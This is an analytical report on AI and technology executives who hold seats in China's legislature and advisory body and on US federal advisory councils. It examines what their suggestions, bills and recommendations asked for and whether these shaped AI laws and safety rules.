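The NPC, China's legislature, had 2,878 deputies in March 2026 (Zhao, *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee*, 2026). The CPPCC, the political advisory body, started its current term with 2,172 members (The China Project, *Beijing reshuffles advisory body ahead of Two Sessions conclave in March*, 2023). Lower-level congresses formally elect the NPC's deputies, but according to a Reuters story carried by TechCentral, the Communist Party in practice picks the members of both bodies every five years.

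A commission created in 2023 reviews deputies' qualifications and supervises how they perform their duties, according to NPC Observer's *NPC to Establish New Agency to Support Delegates* (2023). Zhao reported that the legislature keeps records of deputies' work and ended the credentials of 58 deputies in the year to March 2026. An executive who embarrassed the Party could lose the seat long before the term ended.

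### What a seat allows

A deputy who wants the legislature itself to act has to submit a bill. The bill needs the backing of a delegation, such as the deputies from one province, or of at least 30 deputies, according to NPC Observer's *What Happens to the Delegate Bills Introduced During Annual NPC Sessions?* (2024). A delegation can sponsor a bill only if a majority of its members agree, under the rules of procedure of the National People's Congress (2021).

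Very few deputies' bills advance in their original form. The session's presiding body decides what goes on the agenda, and in the 45 years before 2024 it added a deputies' bill to a session already under way only once, in 1993. The rest go to special committees, which ask ministries and Party bodies for their views and report back towards the end of the year. Only about half of the bills contain a draft law, while the others describe a problem and outline how a law should address it.

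A suggestion is much easier to file because it needs only one deputy. According to *How are deputies' suggestions handled?* (Kong, 2026), it usually goes to a government agency, which must reply within three months, or six at the latest. The agency doesn't have to agree with the suggestion. Kong helps run the commission that distributes the suggestions. In 2025 the commission sent 9,160 of them to 211 organisations.

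For 2025 the legislature's leaders chose 23 priority suggestions and had special committees supervise the agencies' work on them. Under the NPC Standing Committee's plan for work with deputies, *全国人大常委会２０２６年度代表工作计划* (2026), the committee's Party group and chairpersons choose these topics. CPPCC members file proposals, which can ask for much the same things and, like deputies' suggestions, have no legal force of their own.

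Deputies also vote, but the full NPC has never rejected an item on its agenda, according to NPC Observer's *FAQs*. Deputies' discussions can still lead to small changes in a text. Most laws go through the NPC Standing Committee, a much smaller group that meets through the year. Ordinary deputies can attend its meetings by invitation but cannot vote.

Most of China's specific AI rules never go to either vote. Ministries and regulators issued the rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI themselves, according to Legal Daily's *我国提出加快人工智能健康发展立法，专家建议* (2026). An executive who wants to change one of these rules has to persuade the agency that wrote it, and the formal way to try is to submit a suggestion.

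### Rules on private interests

China's Law on Deputies forbids deputies from using their office for personal gain by interfering in particular court cases, tenders or other business dealings. That would cover an executive who pressed a city government to buy their company's software. It does not clearly cover an executive who asks for a national policy that would help the whole industry, and the law has no duty to step aside like the one in American criminal law.

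Amendments made in 2025 require state bodies to invite deputies to take part in relevant work and to listen to their suggestions, according to The Diplomat's *Why Did China Amend Its Law Governing Delegates to People’s Congresses?* (2025). An AI executive who serves as a deputy could therefore discuss a draft with the ministry that regulates the executive's company. The other deputies and the public might never learn what the executive said.

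### Who holds seats

The table lists executives whose seats recent reports confirm. Their terms run until 2028.

| Executive | Company | Body | Report of the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lei Jun | Xiaomi (phones, cars) | NPC | March 2025 |
| Liu Qingfeng | iFlytek (AI) | NPC | March 2025 |
| Li Dongsheng | TCL (televisions, appliances) | NPC | March 2025 |
| Zhou Hongyi | 360 (cybersecurity) | CPPCC | March 2026 |
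| Guo Yufeng | Phytium (processors) | CPPCC | March 2026 |

The 2025 entries come from Shine's *The slippery slope*, and the 2026 entries come from Lv and Zhu's *Chinese Tech Execs Propose Policies to Promote AI Use, Inference Computing Power*. The Reuters story in TechCentral describes Lei as a CPPCC member, but Shine identifies him as an NPC deputy.

Others took seats in 2023, many for the first time. JW Insights, a Chinese technology news service, listed among them Chen Tianshi of the AI chip company Cambricon, He Xiaopeng of the car maker XPeng and several heads of chip companies. It also listed Tang Xiao'ou, founder of the AI company SenseTime, who died that December. Its list does not separate NPC deputies from CPPCC members.

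The same reshuffle removed some of the best-known people in Chinese technology. Pony Ma, who runs Tencent, left the NPC after two five-year terms. AsiaNews (2023) reported that Robin Li of Baidu, William Ding of NetEase and Wang Xiaochuan, the founder of Sogou, were left off the CPPCC list in January. JW Insights reported that Yang Yuanqing of Lenovo and the investor Shen Nanpeng were also left off.

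JW Insights attributed the departures to expired terms, which is true but does not explain why Lei and Liu got new terms. Most observers saw a change in the Party's priorities. Reuters' *At China political meeting, internet bosses are out, chip execs are in* (2023) linked the change to a drive to bring in more people from hardware companies. Bloomberg's *China NPC Delegate Picks Favor Chip Experts Over Internet Tycoons* described the picks as a sign of lingering distrust of private enterprise after a two-year campaign against internet companies, and of a focus on winning the technology race with the United States.

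Bloomberg also expected Ma and Li to lose influence, since both had promoted policies that the government later adopted. This assumes that their proposals helped persuade the government, but Ma and Li may simply have anticipated what it already planned to do.

Ma still had access to the leadership after losing his seat. President Xi Jinping can invite the founder of an AI company to meet him whether or not the founder has a seat. In February 2025 Xi held a meeting with business leaders at which Lei and five other executives spoke. Fortune (2025) reported that Ma and Liang Wenfeng, founder of the AI company DeepSeek, also attended.

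### What the executives ask for

Official statistics count all suggestions together, so they do not show how many came from technology executives or concerned AI safety. The table sorts examples of executives' requests from four press articles: Shine's article, Lv and Zhu's article, South China Morning Post's *China’s lawmakers call for more AI development to catch up with US* (2024), and The World of Chinese's *Two Sessions Proposals You Shouldn’t Miss in 2026* (2026).

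| Year | Support for the industry | Safety provisions |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Miao Wei (ZTE) and Ma Kui (China Mobile): more computing infrastructure. Cao Peng (JD.com): Chinese-made AI chips. Liu Qingfeng (iFlytek): a national push for artificial general intelligence | Lou Xiangping (China Mobile): hold chatbot providers responsible for mishaps |
| 2025 | None reported | Lei Jun (Xiaomi): action on deepfakes. Liu Qingfeng (iFlytek): action on false output. Li Dongsheng (TCL): labels on AI content, with penalties |
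| 2026 | Zhou Hongyi (360): computing power and chips for running AI models. Guo Yufeng (Phytium): compensation for the risks of switching to Chinese industrial control systems | Guo Yufeng (Phytium): clearer liability law for AI. Xu Lijin (a robotics company): recording lights and traceability for devices such as AI glasses |

Counted individually, six of the executives' requests were for support and six were for safety provisions. This even split means little, because the *South China Morning Post* article was about China's attempt to catch up with the United States and the Shine article was about the dangers of AI. The apparent turn towards safety in 2025 may be due entirely to the choice of articles.

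Lei asked for better technology for recognising AI content, easier collection of evidence, heavier criminal penalties for crimes committed with AI, and AI ethics lessons in schools. Most of the burden would fall on criminals and the state. Liu proposed a regularly updated database of trustworthy information with credibility labels, and asked regulators and platforms to build systems for managing false output. A company like iFlytek could use such a database in its own products.

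Li wanted stricter rules, under which companies that failed to label AI content would be fined or lose their qualifications. He also wanted such content to be traceable across platforms. TCL mainly sells televisions and appliances, so these rules would probably burden it less than the companies that run AI services and social platforms. Of the proposals, Lou's accountability scheme most directly concerned the proposer's own industry, since telecoms companies also offer AI services.

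None of the six asked for outside audits of powerful models or for tests of dangerous abilities before release. Chinese companies already had to register language models and get approval before offering them to the public, and regulators had approved more than 40 by March 2024, according to the *South China Morning Post*. An executive might reasonably think more testing was unnecessary, but outside audits and pre-release tests are also among the safety provisions most likely to delay a company's products.

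Zhou publicly asked for lighter regulation in 2025. He argued that AI companies should police themselves and that regulators should not shut a model down over every mistake, because companies can correct errors and a tolerant approach would produce more firms like DeepSeek, Shine reported. Zhou founded a company that sells security products, which gives him a commercial reason to warn about AI's dangers, so a wish to sell those products does not easily explain his request for lighter rules.

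### What happens to the requests

Zhao reported that agencies had replied to every suggestion from the 2025 session and had resolved, or scheduled for resolution, 75.4% of the issues raised. Deputies submitted 269 bills that year. The legislature had adopted or begun reviewing 27 of the laws these bills proposed to pass or change, and had put another 50 in its legislative plans.

These figures do not measure influence. An agency can "schedule" an issue for years, and it can count a suggestion as resolved even if it was going to act anyway. Bills have the same problem. The founder of NPC Observer calculates in *The Case of Dwindling NPC Delegate Bills* (Changhao, 2025) that more than 60% of the 2025 bills concerned projects already in the legislature's plans.

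Officials also shape what deputies ask for. Changhao describes a system, introduced from 2020, in which government bodies brief deputies before the session, explain their priorities and recommend topics. The deputies' delegations then check submissions against political, legal and quality standards. Suggestions are harder to screen because most have only one signature. Their number has kept rising, while the number of bills fell to 226 in March 2026, the lowest in at least two decades (Changhao, 2026).

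This makes it hard to attribute a rule to the deputy who requested it. Suppose a regulator tells deputies in January that it is worried about fraud using cloned voices. An executive asks for action in March, and a rule follows in June. The executive's request would match the rule, even though the idea had come from the regulator.

Deputies sometimes change the law. NPC Observer cites a study by the law professor Xing Binwen, who read committee reports on 10,072 bills by deputies from 1983 to 2015. Xing found evidence that earlier bills had put several major laws on the agenda, including the consumer protection law of 1993. In 2007 the legislature amended its law on civil lawsuits, based mainly on a bill whose lead sponsor was the president of a provincial high court. This was an isolated case, because few deputies submit a usable legal text. Xing could not measure how often bills changed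 the content of government drafts, because the bills are not public.

The replies to the 2025 bills show how agencies put off or reject requests for new laws. One group of deputies proposed a Data Resource Law covering matters such as property rights in data and data trading. The National Data Administration replied that existing policies already covered these matters and promised to study whether a law was feasible (Changhao, 2026, *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals*). It and other agencies rejected a proposed law on sending data abroad. That year's replies contained no meaningful update on the AI law, which deputies had requested several times.

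### The comprehensive AI law

China still had no dedicated national AI law in early November 2026. A 2017 government plan aimed to have a first framework of AI laws, ethical norms and policies by 2025, and the State Council, China's cabinet, listed a draft AI law for submission to the legislature in both 2023 and 2024.

Deputies pushed for an AI law in bills. In reply to one from 2023, a committee promised to urge the agencies to speed up drafting, so that the law could enter a yearly plan "when the conditions are ripe". In 2024, the deputy Fang Yan led a bill proposing stronger protection for state secrets and measures against spying with AI. According to the reply, the Ministry of Science and Technology was leading the work and had a "framework draft" (Changhao, 2025, *Updates on NPC Delegates’ 2024 Legislative Proposals*).

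The State Council's 2025 plan no longer listed the draft AI law and called only for efforts to "advance legislation for the sound development of AI", according to Geopolitechs' *China's AI Law* (2025). Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in the article, argued that the new wording did not make the law less important and that it left room to coordinate a general AI law with narrower laws on data, algorithms and particular uses.

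Deputies had tried again that March. Their bill would have banned some uses of AI, placed high-risk systems under strict regulation and set out who was liable for harm. In it, they also asked for more money for AI research and for policies to attract talent. The lead sponsor was Quan Heng, the Party secretary of the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, so the best-documented attempt to get broad safety provisions into national law came from an academic institution, not a technology company.

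Official language grew more urgent in 2026, but the law did not move visibly closer to a vote:

- **March.** Zhao's report promised to strengthen "legislative research" on AI.
- **May.** The State Council said it would accelerate comprehensive AI legislation. Yet no AI law appeared among the 14 drafts it planned to submit that year, or in its longer list of drafts in preparation, which National Law Review's *China’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026) translated.
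- **July.** The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up work on the law, according to IT之家's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026).
- **November.** An official from the same agency repeated the promise on the 3rd, Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported. Three days later the Standing Committee passed several laws, none of them on AI, and ratified an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

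Zhou asked for lighter regulation in March 2025, and two months later the State Council's plan no longer included the draft law. This timing is slight evidence that executives delayed the law, but Zhou was talking about how regulators should treat models that make mistakes, and nothing in the reports connects his remarks to the plan.

Two Chinese legal scholars offer another explanation in China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). They defend writing rules for particular uses before a general law, arguing that risks differ greatly between industries and that lawmakers can learn what works from court cases and local experiments. The government could have reached that view without any help from executives. The view also fits the government's actions, since regulators kept issuing narrower rules while the general law was pending.

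China still regulates AI companies despite the delay. Geopolitechs reported that in June 2025 Shanghai's internet regulator announced penalties against generative AI services that had skipped required security assessments, among other failings. Later that year the legislature added AI clauses to the Cybersecurity Law. If executives had captured Chinese AI policy as a whole, they would presumably have prevented at least some of these measures.

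### Lei Jun's suggestion on deepfakes

Lei's 2025 suggestion looks at first like a success. He called the misuse of AI to imitate faces and voices a "disaster zone" in early March, and within two weeks China had new rules requiring labels on AI-generated content. The order of events suggests otherwise:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2023 | Rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes, take effect and require labels on realistic fakes |
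| 14 September 2024 | The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes draft labelling rules for comment |
| Early March 2025 | Lei submits his suggestion |
| 14 March 2025 | The regulator and three other agencies publish the final labelling rules |
| 26 March 2025 | The NPC assigns that year's suggestions to agencies for reply |
| 1 September 2025 | The labelling rules take effect |

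The regulator had published its draft almost six months before Lei spoke. It issued the final rules 12 days before the NPC formally assigned the year's suggestions, so the official reply process cannot have produced the rules. Lei could have spoken to the regulator earlier, or Xiaomi could have commented on the draft. Either is a more plausible route of influence than the suggestion.

The rules also do not closely match Lei's main requests, which were for recognition technology, evidence collection, heavier criminal penalties and education. They require AI services to put a visible label on content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's data, and they require platforms to check for these labels. A label helps with recognition only if whoever made the fake has left it in place. The 2026 legislative agenda that Changhao published includes a revision of the Criminal Procedure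 Law, which governs trials, but not of the Criminal Law, which sets the penalties.

Li's request for mandatory labels was much closer to the final rules, but it came at the same meeting, so the dates also rule it out as a cause. His one stricter request was for companies that broke the rules to be fined or lose their qualifications. The final text created no new penalties and left agencies to punish violations under existing law.

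The four questions for judging an office holder's influence have fairly clear answers in Lei's case. His seat let him ask an agency for action and get a reply. He asked for measures against deepfakes, most of which would cost Xiaomi little. The main change that followed was a labelling rule that served the government's stated aim of making AI content recognisable, and it more likely came from the regulator's earlier draft than from Lei's suggestion. This is not capture, nor is it expertise transfer, because nothing in the final rules can be traced to Lei's knowledge.

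By 2026 some deputies thought the labels were too easy to remove. One of them, Liu Xiaojing, called for permanent watermarks, according to *The World of Chinese*. A future rule on watermarks would be a better test of deputies' influence if the regulator had not already published its own draft.

Legal changes that executives request can take years. In 2022, Baidu's Robin Li, then still a member of the CPPCC, asked China to amend its traffic laws to help bring self-driving cars to market, Communications Today reported. Baidu was investing heavily in the technology. In August 2026, the Standing Committee reviewed a draft Road Traffic Safety Law with a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

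Li had been out of office for more than three years by then. The Ministry of Public Security drafted the revision when self-driving cars were already a concern for many companies and the police. Guo had also asked for clearer liability rules for autonomous driving that March. Li may have helped put the subject on the agenda, but his former seat can hardly explain the draft's wording. Whether the chapter makes roads safer or mainly helps companies sell cars depends on its terms, such as who pays after a crash.

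### Why the Party gives executives seats

One possible reason is that the seats keep the government informed. Executives know what their companies can do and what limits them, and the system requires an agency to answer them. Liu's warning in 2024 that China had to acknowledge its gap with American AI companies was probably useful to officials, especially because he had a reason to make his own industry look strong. But in the briefings before each session, the government informs the executives, and officials can hear from any company by inviting its founder to a meeting.

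Individual deputies may have had more freedom in the past. *The Completed Construction of the Xi Jinping System of Governance*, from the American think tank CSIS, describes the NPC as starting to gain some influence of its own during the reform era, before Xi's rule. The present vetting system gives deputies less room to propose ideas the government does not expect.

A second reading is that seats reward company leaders and tie them to the Party. This reading best explains the 2023 reshuffle. Pony Ma and Robin Li knew as much about technology as before, but their industry had fallen out of favour, while chip makers had become important to China's contest with the United States. The reading also fits Truex's finding that a seat makes a deputy's company more profitable, mostly through reputation. Executives have a good reason to stay loyal because the seat is valuable and the Party can take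 it away.

If this reading is right, the usual worry, that executives will capture the state's rules, is a smaller danger than the state using the seats to keep executives in line, including on safety. An executive who knew of a serious fault in a politically important AI system might hesitate to raise it as a deputy. This is a guess, since a warning that nobody gave would leave no record.

A third interpretation is that the seats serve as a public platform. Chinese media cover famous deputies' suggestions closely, so an executive can present the company as responsible and draw attention to its field with little effort. Lei's remarks on deepfakes got wide coverage even though the regulator was about to publish its rules. Zhou's 2026 proposal, which predicted an "era of billions of intelligent agents", was useful publicity for the kind of AI he wanted the state to support.

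These readings can all be true of one person. The Party may choose Lei for his standing and loyalty, Lei may use the seat for publicity, and an official may still learn something from his suggestion. The evidence is strongest for selection by standing and loyalty, because this explains who gets a seat and who loses one. It is weakest for the reading that the seats inform the state. Evidence for that would be an AI rule that an agency changed after a deputy's suggestion, in a way it had not already planned. The agencies' written replies to executives' suggestions would be the natural place to look, but they would need to be published in full.

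## AI executives on United States advisory councils

American advisory councils can only make recommendations, but they leave a much fuller record than China's deputies do. They usually publish their recommendations, so anyone can compare them with later laws and orders.

Since 2018, AI executives have held prominent advisory seats on three federal bodies: the National Security Commission on AI, the Department of Homeland Security's AI Safety and Security Board, and the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) during President Trump's second administration.

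| | Security commission | Homeland Security board | Current PCAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 2018–2021 | 2024–2025 | Since 2025 |
| Created by | Act of Congress | Homeland Security secretary, on the President's order | Executive order |
| Members | 15 | 22 | 13 named in March 2026, limit of 24 |
| From business | 6 | 13 | 12 |
| Task | Advance AI for national security | Advise on AI in critical infrastructure | Advise the President on science and technology |

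The count of members from business includes former executives, investors and companies' technical leaders.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the commission in the defence act of August 2018 and asked it how the United States could advance AI to meet its security and defence needs. Protecting consumers from unsafe products was therefore not its main task. Senior members of six congressional committees chose 12 of the 15 commissioners, the defence secretary chose two and the commerce secretary chose one.

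Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. The other members included Safra Catz, who ran Oracle, and Andy Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andrew Moore of Google, who led research or technical work at their companies, were also members. Most of the others came from universities, non-profit laboratories and government.

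The commissioners' companies had a lot to gain from government spending on AI. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle had all bid for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The commission later proposed doubling federal spending on non-defence AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. Some of that money would have gone on computing power, which all three companies sell.

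Eric Schmidt was still on the board of Google's parent company, Alphabet, when he became chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. He left the board in June 2019 but kept a large shareholding. CNBC reported in 2022 that he and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he chaired the commission, but it found no indication that he had broken ethics rules. The investments gave Schmidt a financial interest in the growth of the AI industry as a whole, but they are not evidence that he chose any recommendation for that reason.

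### The court rulings on openness

At first, the commission worked largely in private. The Electronic Privacy Information Center requested its records in 2019 and then sued. That December, Judge Trevor McFadden of the federal district court in Washington ruled that the commission was subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from federal agencies. He held that Congress had set up the commission as an independent establishment within the executive branch.

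The privacy group also argued that the commission had to hold open meetings under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The government replied that a body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee. McFadden rejected that argument in June 2020 because he found nothing in either law to stop both from applying. The commission held its first public plenary meeting the following month.

The records the group obtained included a 2019 slide presentation about China's technology industry. Citing it in The Intercept in May 2020, the writer Naomi Klein argued that Schmidt was using competition with China to press for public spending that would benefit technology companies. The slides support her claim that the commission saw China as a reason for more spending. But that view was common in Washington at the time, including among officials with no technology investments.

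The second ruling came too late to open the commission's early decisions to the public. The commissioners had agreed on a first set of recommendations in March 2020, and lawmakers had some of the commission's most successful advice before outsiders could watch a full meeting. Congress used some of the March recommendations in that year's defence act.

### What Congress did with the advice

The commission issued its final report, more than 700 pages long, in March 2021. The report gave lawmakers draft legal text as well as proposals, which made its advice easy to use. Comparing the draft text with the laws that Congress passed also helps investigators judge the commission's influence.

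| Recommendation | What happened | The commission's likely role |
|---|---|---|
| A steering committee on emerging technology for defence and intelligence leaders | Congress authorised one in the 2021 defence act | Probably the main source |
| A national computing resource for AI researchers | Congress created a planning task force, and a pilot began in 2024 | One of several supporters |
| A 40% tax credit for chip manufacturing | Congress passed a 25% credit in 2022 | Supported an existing proposal |
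| A public promise that only humans can authorise nuclear weapons use | A 2022 nuclear policy review kept humans "in the loop" | Restated existing policy |
| An academy to train digital experts for government | Congress did not create it | None |

The steering committee is the best example of advice that Congress adopted. The commission proposed such a body, and Congress authorised one within a year. The commission also wanted a higher rank for the Pentagon's AI centre, and the same act made the centre's director report to the deputy defence secretary. Both changes concerned the Pentagon's organisation and did not relax any duty on AI companies.

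The research computing resource had backers besides the commission. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy of Stanford University were already campaigning for a national research cloud, and members of both parties introduced a bill in 2020, so Congress might well have taken up the idea without the commission's help. When the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024, companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia contributed to it. The pilot gave researchers outside the big companies access to computing they might not have been able to afford, and it gave the companies possible future customers.

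The commission's influence on chip policy looks smaller given the order of events. Lawmakers introduced a bill with a 40% tax credit in June 2020, nine months before the commission's final report, and Congress had authorised grants for chip factories by January 2021. The commission's members did not invent the policy, though the commission may have helped to keep up support for it.

### What the commission said about safety

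The final report has a chapter on "justified confidence", meaning good reasons to trust an AI system before using it. The commissioners wanted the Pentagon and other agencies to test systems throughout their use, document how they worked and keep people responsible for their decisions. They also asked the government to assess the risks of AI systems that could affect Americans' rights and allow independent testing of them.

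These proposals would have placed duties mainly on agencies, although agencies could have passed some on to contractors. The commission did not propose that companies test commercial models before release. That omission suited the technology companies, but it is weak evidence of capture, because the commission's task was national security and it closed more than a year before ChatGPT made powerful chatbots a mass product.

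The commission's advice on weapons drew more criticism. The commissioners endorsed the existing United States policy of opposing a worldwide ban on autonomous weapons, arguing that countries could use them lawfully if they tested them properly and a human commander authorised their use. They also doubted that anyone could check whether Russia or China was obeying a ban. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against such weapons, told the BBC that the report could lead to the spread of weapons that decide whom to kill.

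Defenders of the commission can cite its testing chapter as a possible example of executives bringing their expertise to government. Horvitz and Moore knew how AI systems fail outside the laboratory, and the chapter treats testing as a continuing task instead of a single check before purchase. But some other commissioners had run government research programmes, and agencies had their own testing specialists, so readers cannot tell from the final text alone who contributed the idea.

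### The AI Safety and Security Board

The Homeland Security board's mandate was much closer to AI safety. In his October 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden directed the homeland security secretary to set up the board. Its role was to advise on security, resilience and incident response related to the use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as power grids, water systems, hospitals and airports.

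The secretary, Alejandro Mayorkas, named 22 members in April 2024. They included the leaders of most of the largest AI companies:

- Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic
- Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Alphabet
- Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Lisa Su of AMD, which make AI chips

The heads of Delta Air Lines and the oil company Occidental Petroleum represented businesses that might use AI in infrastructure. Other members included a governor, a mayor, AI researchers and civil rights leaders. Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies, which explains why Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had no seat.

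Critics thought companies had too many seats on a board meant to address dangers from their own products. Thirteen members were chief executives of companies, and only a handful worked for groups that might campaign against those companies. Mayorkas defended the choice, saying he wanted practical solutions from people building and using the technology. Six of the companies competed with one another to sell AI models or the computing power to run them, so they would not agree on everything.

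The department created the board under a section of the Homeland Security Act that lets the secretary exempt an advisory committee from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. A fair argument for the exemption is that a power company may not want to describe its weaknesses in public, but the exemption also makes members' influence harder to trace. The board's published advice does not show, for example, whether Altman asked for a stricter duty or Pichai argued against one.

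### The November 2024 framework

The department published the board's main product, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, on 14 November 2024. The voluntary framework divided responsibility among cloud companies, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government.

The department and the board asked AI developers to:

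- build security into their products from the start
- evaluate models for dangerous capabilities
- make sure that models followed human-centred values
- support independent assessments of models that posed heightened risks to infrastructure

If a water company uses an AI model to help decide when to open its valves, then under the framework the cloud provider should protect the data centre and report suspicious activity, and the developer should test the model for dangerous behaviour. The water company should monitor how the model performs in its own system and tell the developer what goes wrong. A rule for developers alone would miss some faults, because a model that works well in a test may give bad advice when a sensor fails.

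This division of tasks is probably the framework's most useful part, and the board had the right mix of members to work it out, because an airline or energy company knows things about its equipment that an AI developer does not. If companies had used the framework and found faults they would otherwise have missed, that would have been good evidence of expertise transfer.

Most of what the board asked developers to do was already policy or something they had promised. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon had promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test models internally and externally before release. Adobe, IBM and Nvidia, whose chief executives also joined the board, made similar commitments that September. Biden's executive order went further on one point by requiring developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results.

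The department had no general power to order AI developers to test their models, so a voluntary framework may have been the most it could produce. To prove that the framework was a way to delay binding rules, a critic would need evidence that the department had planned to recommend mandatory testing and that board members had talked it out of doing so.

### How the board ended

Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. At about the same time, the Department of Homeland Security ended all memberships of its advisory committees, including those of the AI board. The department said it was stopping the misuse of resources and putting national security first. The board's members had served for less than nine months and had issued the framework less than ten weeks earlier.

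The framework never became a binding rule. Companies could still follow it, but the board was no longer there to explain or update it. Board members could advise a secretary, and their joint requests were mostly for things that the largest AI companies on the board had already promised. No binding safety provision became stricter or weaker as a result.

The end of the board also shows how easily members can lose their seats. A new administration removed Altman, Nadella and Pichai at once, even though they ran some of the most powerful companies in the country. They could still meet the President, but the civil rights leaders who lost their seats at the same time probably had fewer other ways to reach him.

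### A council of chief executives

Trump re-established PCAST in January 2025 with an order that revoked the one for Biden's council, and he extended the new council that September (Federal Register, 2025). In February 2026, Representative Valerie Foushee and other members of Congress wrote to its co-chairs, David Sacks and Michael Kratsios, to criticise its lack of public activity (Office of Rep. Foushee, 2026).

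The first 13 members came five weeks later, on 25 March. Taylor (2026), in *White House Announces PCAST Members*, lists their posts. Nine have a clear connection to AI models, chips, computing or AI investment:

| Member | Main company tie |
|---|---|
| Mark Zuckerberg | Chief executive of Meta |
| Sergey Brin | Former president of Alphabet |
| Jensen Huang | Chief executive of Nvidia |
| Lisa Su | Chief executive of AMD |
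| Larry Ellison | Executive chairman of Oracle |
| Safra Catz | Vice chair and former chief executive of Oracle |
| Michael Dell | Chief executive of Dell Technologies |
| Marc Andreessen | General partner at Andreessen Horowitz |
| David Friedberg | Former chief executive of The Climate Corporation, which uses data to advise farmers |

Jacob DeWitte and Bob Mumgaard run nuclear energy companies, which could sell power to data centres. Fred Ehrsam co-founded the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and now runs a neurotechnology start-up. The physicist John Martinis is the only university scientist. He led Google's work on quantum computer hardware and later co-founded a quantum computing company.

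Goldman (2026) pointed out in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council* that Trump had left out Altman and Elon Musk. Amodei was not on the list either, so the council has no member from OpenAI or Anthropic, which both had seats on the Homeland Security board. Huang and Su also sat on that board, and Catz served on the security commission, so some executives have advised administrations of both parties.

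Earlier councils also had members from large companies, but they were usually not chief executives. Of the 15 people on PCAST in Trump's first term, Taylor counts eight university scientists and seven people from industry. Only two of the seven were chief executives, and the other five led research or technology at their companies. Taylor found a similar pattern under Presidents Clinton, Bush, Obama and Biden.

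The minutes of PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024) list William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, among 28 members. In 2026 Huang took the company's seat. Dally could explain how chips work at least as well as Huang can, and both had reasons to want Nvidia to do well. But Huang has more responsibility for the company's sales and more authority to make commitments on its behalf.

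### The case for and against the members

The White House described the members as some of the country's "foremost luminaries in science and technology" in *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors*. In an earlier fact sheet quoted by FedScoop, it promised that the council would "dismantle barriers to scientific progress". Several members have strong technical records. Brin, Huang and Su belong to the National Academy of Engineering, and Martinis has a Nobel Prize, according to the academy's *NAE Members Appointed to President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2026).

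These records show that the members know about more than business, but not that they know how to keep a powerful model under control. Huang and Su are experts on chips, and a chip designer may have no more experience of testing a model for dangerous behaviour than a university physicist. Brin is probably the council's closest link to a leading model developer, since Google builds the Gemini models.

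*President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026), from the education researchers' association AERA, contrasts the new council's emphasis on AI and quantum technology with that of earlier councils. The President's order requires members to bring a range of viewpoints and knowledge across science, technology and education. The limit of 24 members includes the two co-chairs, so Trump can still appoint nine more people, which would be enough to give researchers a large share of the seats.

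The narrow membership matters more because the President has few alternatives. In *Billionaires, chip makers and one physicist* (2026), Rock-Torcivia calls PCAST the only group of outside advisers that makes recommendations to the President on science, technology and innovation policy. Officials can ask other experts for help, but those experts do not have the same standing role.

### What PCAST can do in private

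PCAST members have better access to government information than ordinary lobbyists do. A published White House order requires agencies to give the council scientific and technical information when its co-chairs request it, as far as the law allows. The co-chairs can also request security clearances so that members can advise on classified matters. A company leader on the council might learn what officials fear about AI while advising them on how to respond.

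Biden's council held public meetings. A 2024 Department of Energy notice, *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST)*, announced an open meeting with a livestream, and the council also published minutes. MeriTalk reported in March 2026 that the White House had not yet given a timeline for the new council's first meeting.

The public may not be able to tell who wrote a recommendation from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, even if the full council meets openly. The executive order that established the council lets it set up smaller groups to give it preliminary information, and federal rules generally do not require open meetings for subcommittees that report only to their parent committee. Members could draft a finding in a closed group, then approve it in public with little discussion.

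Conflict-of-interest rules may not constrain council members much either. According to FedScoop, the order allows members to be both "distinguished individuals and representatives from sectors" outside government. Section 208, the federal conflict-of-interest law, does not apply to representatives, and a broad report on AI risk is probably too general for the law to require other members to step aside from work on it.

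### The report on AI risk

In October 2026 the White House's new AI task force gave the council its most important AI assignment so far, a report on risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission led the task force, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). The biosecurity part of the report also covers dual-use applications, which can do both good and harm, such as a model that helps design medicines but could also help design a toxin.

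The assignment differs from what the White House first said about the council. In March, the White House promised that the council would focus on the American workforce, and Sacks wrote that members would help America win in AI. The request for a risk report suggests that the government's priorities had changed by October. Nothing published about the request indicates that PCAST members asked for it.

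The council could reach findings that affect its members' companies in different ways:

| Subject | A possible recommendation | Members whose companies it could affect |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity and infrastructure | Stricter security for data centres | Ellison, Catz, Brin, Zuckerberg |
| Biosecurity and dual use | Tests for dangerous biological knowledge before release | Brin, Zuckerberg |
| Model control and accountability | Limits on releasing models openly, or liability for harm | Brin, Zuckerberg, Andreessen |
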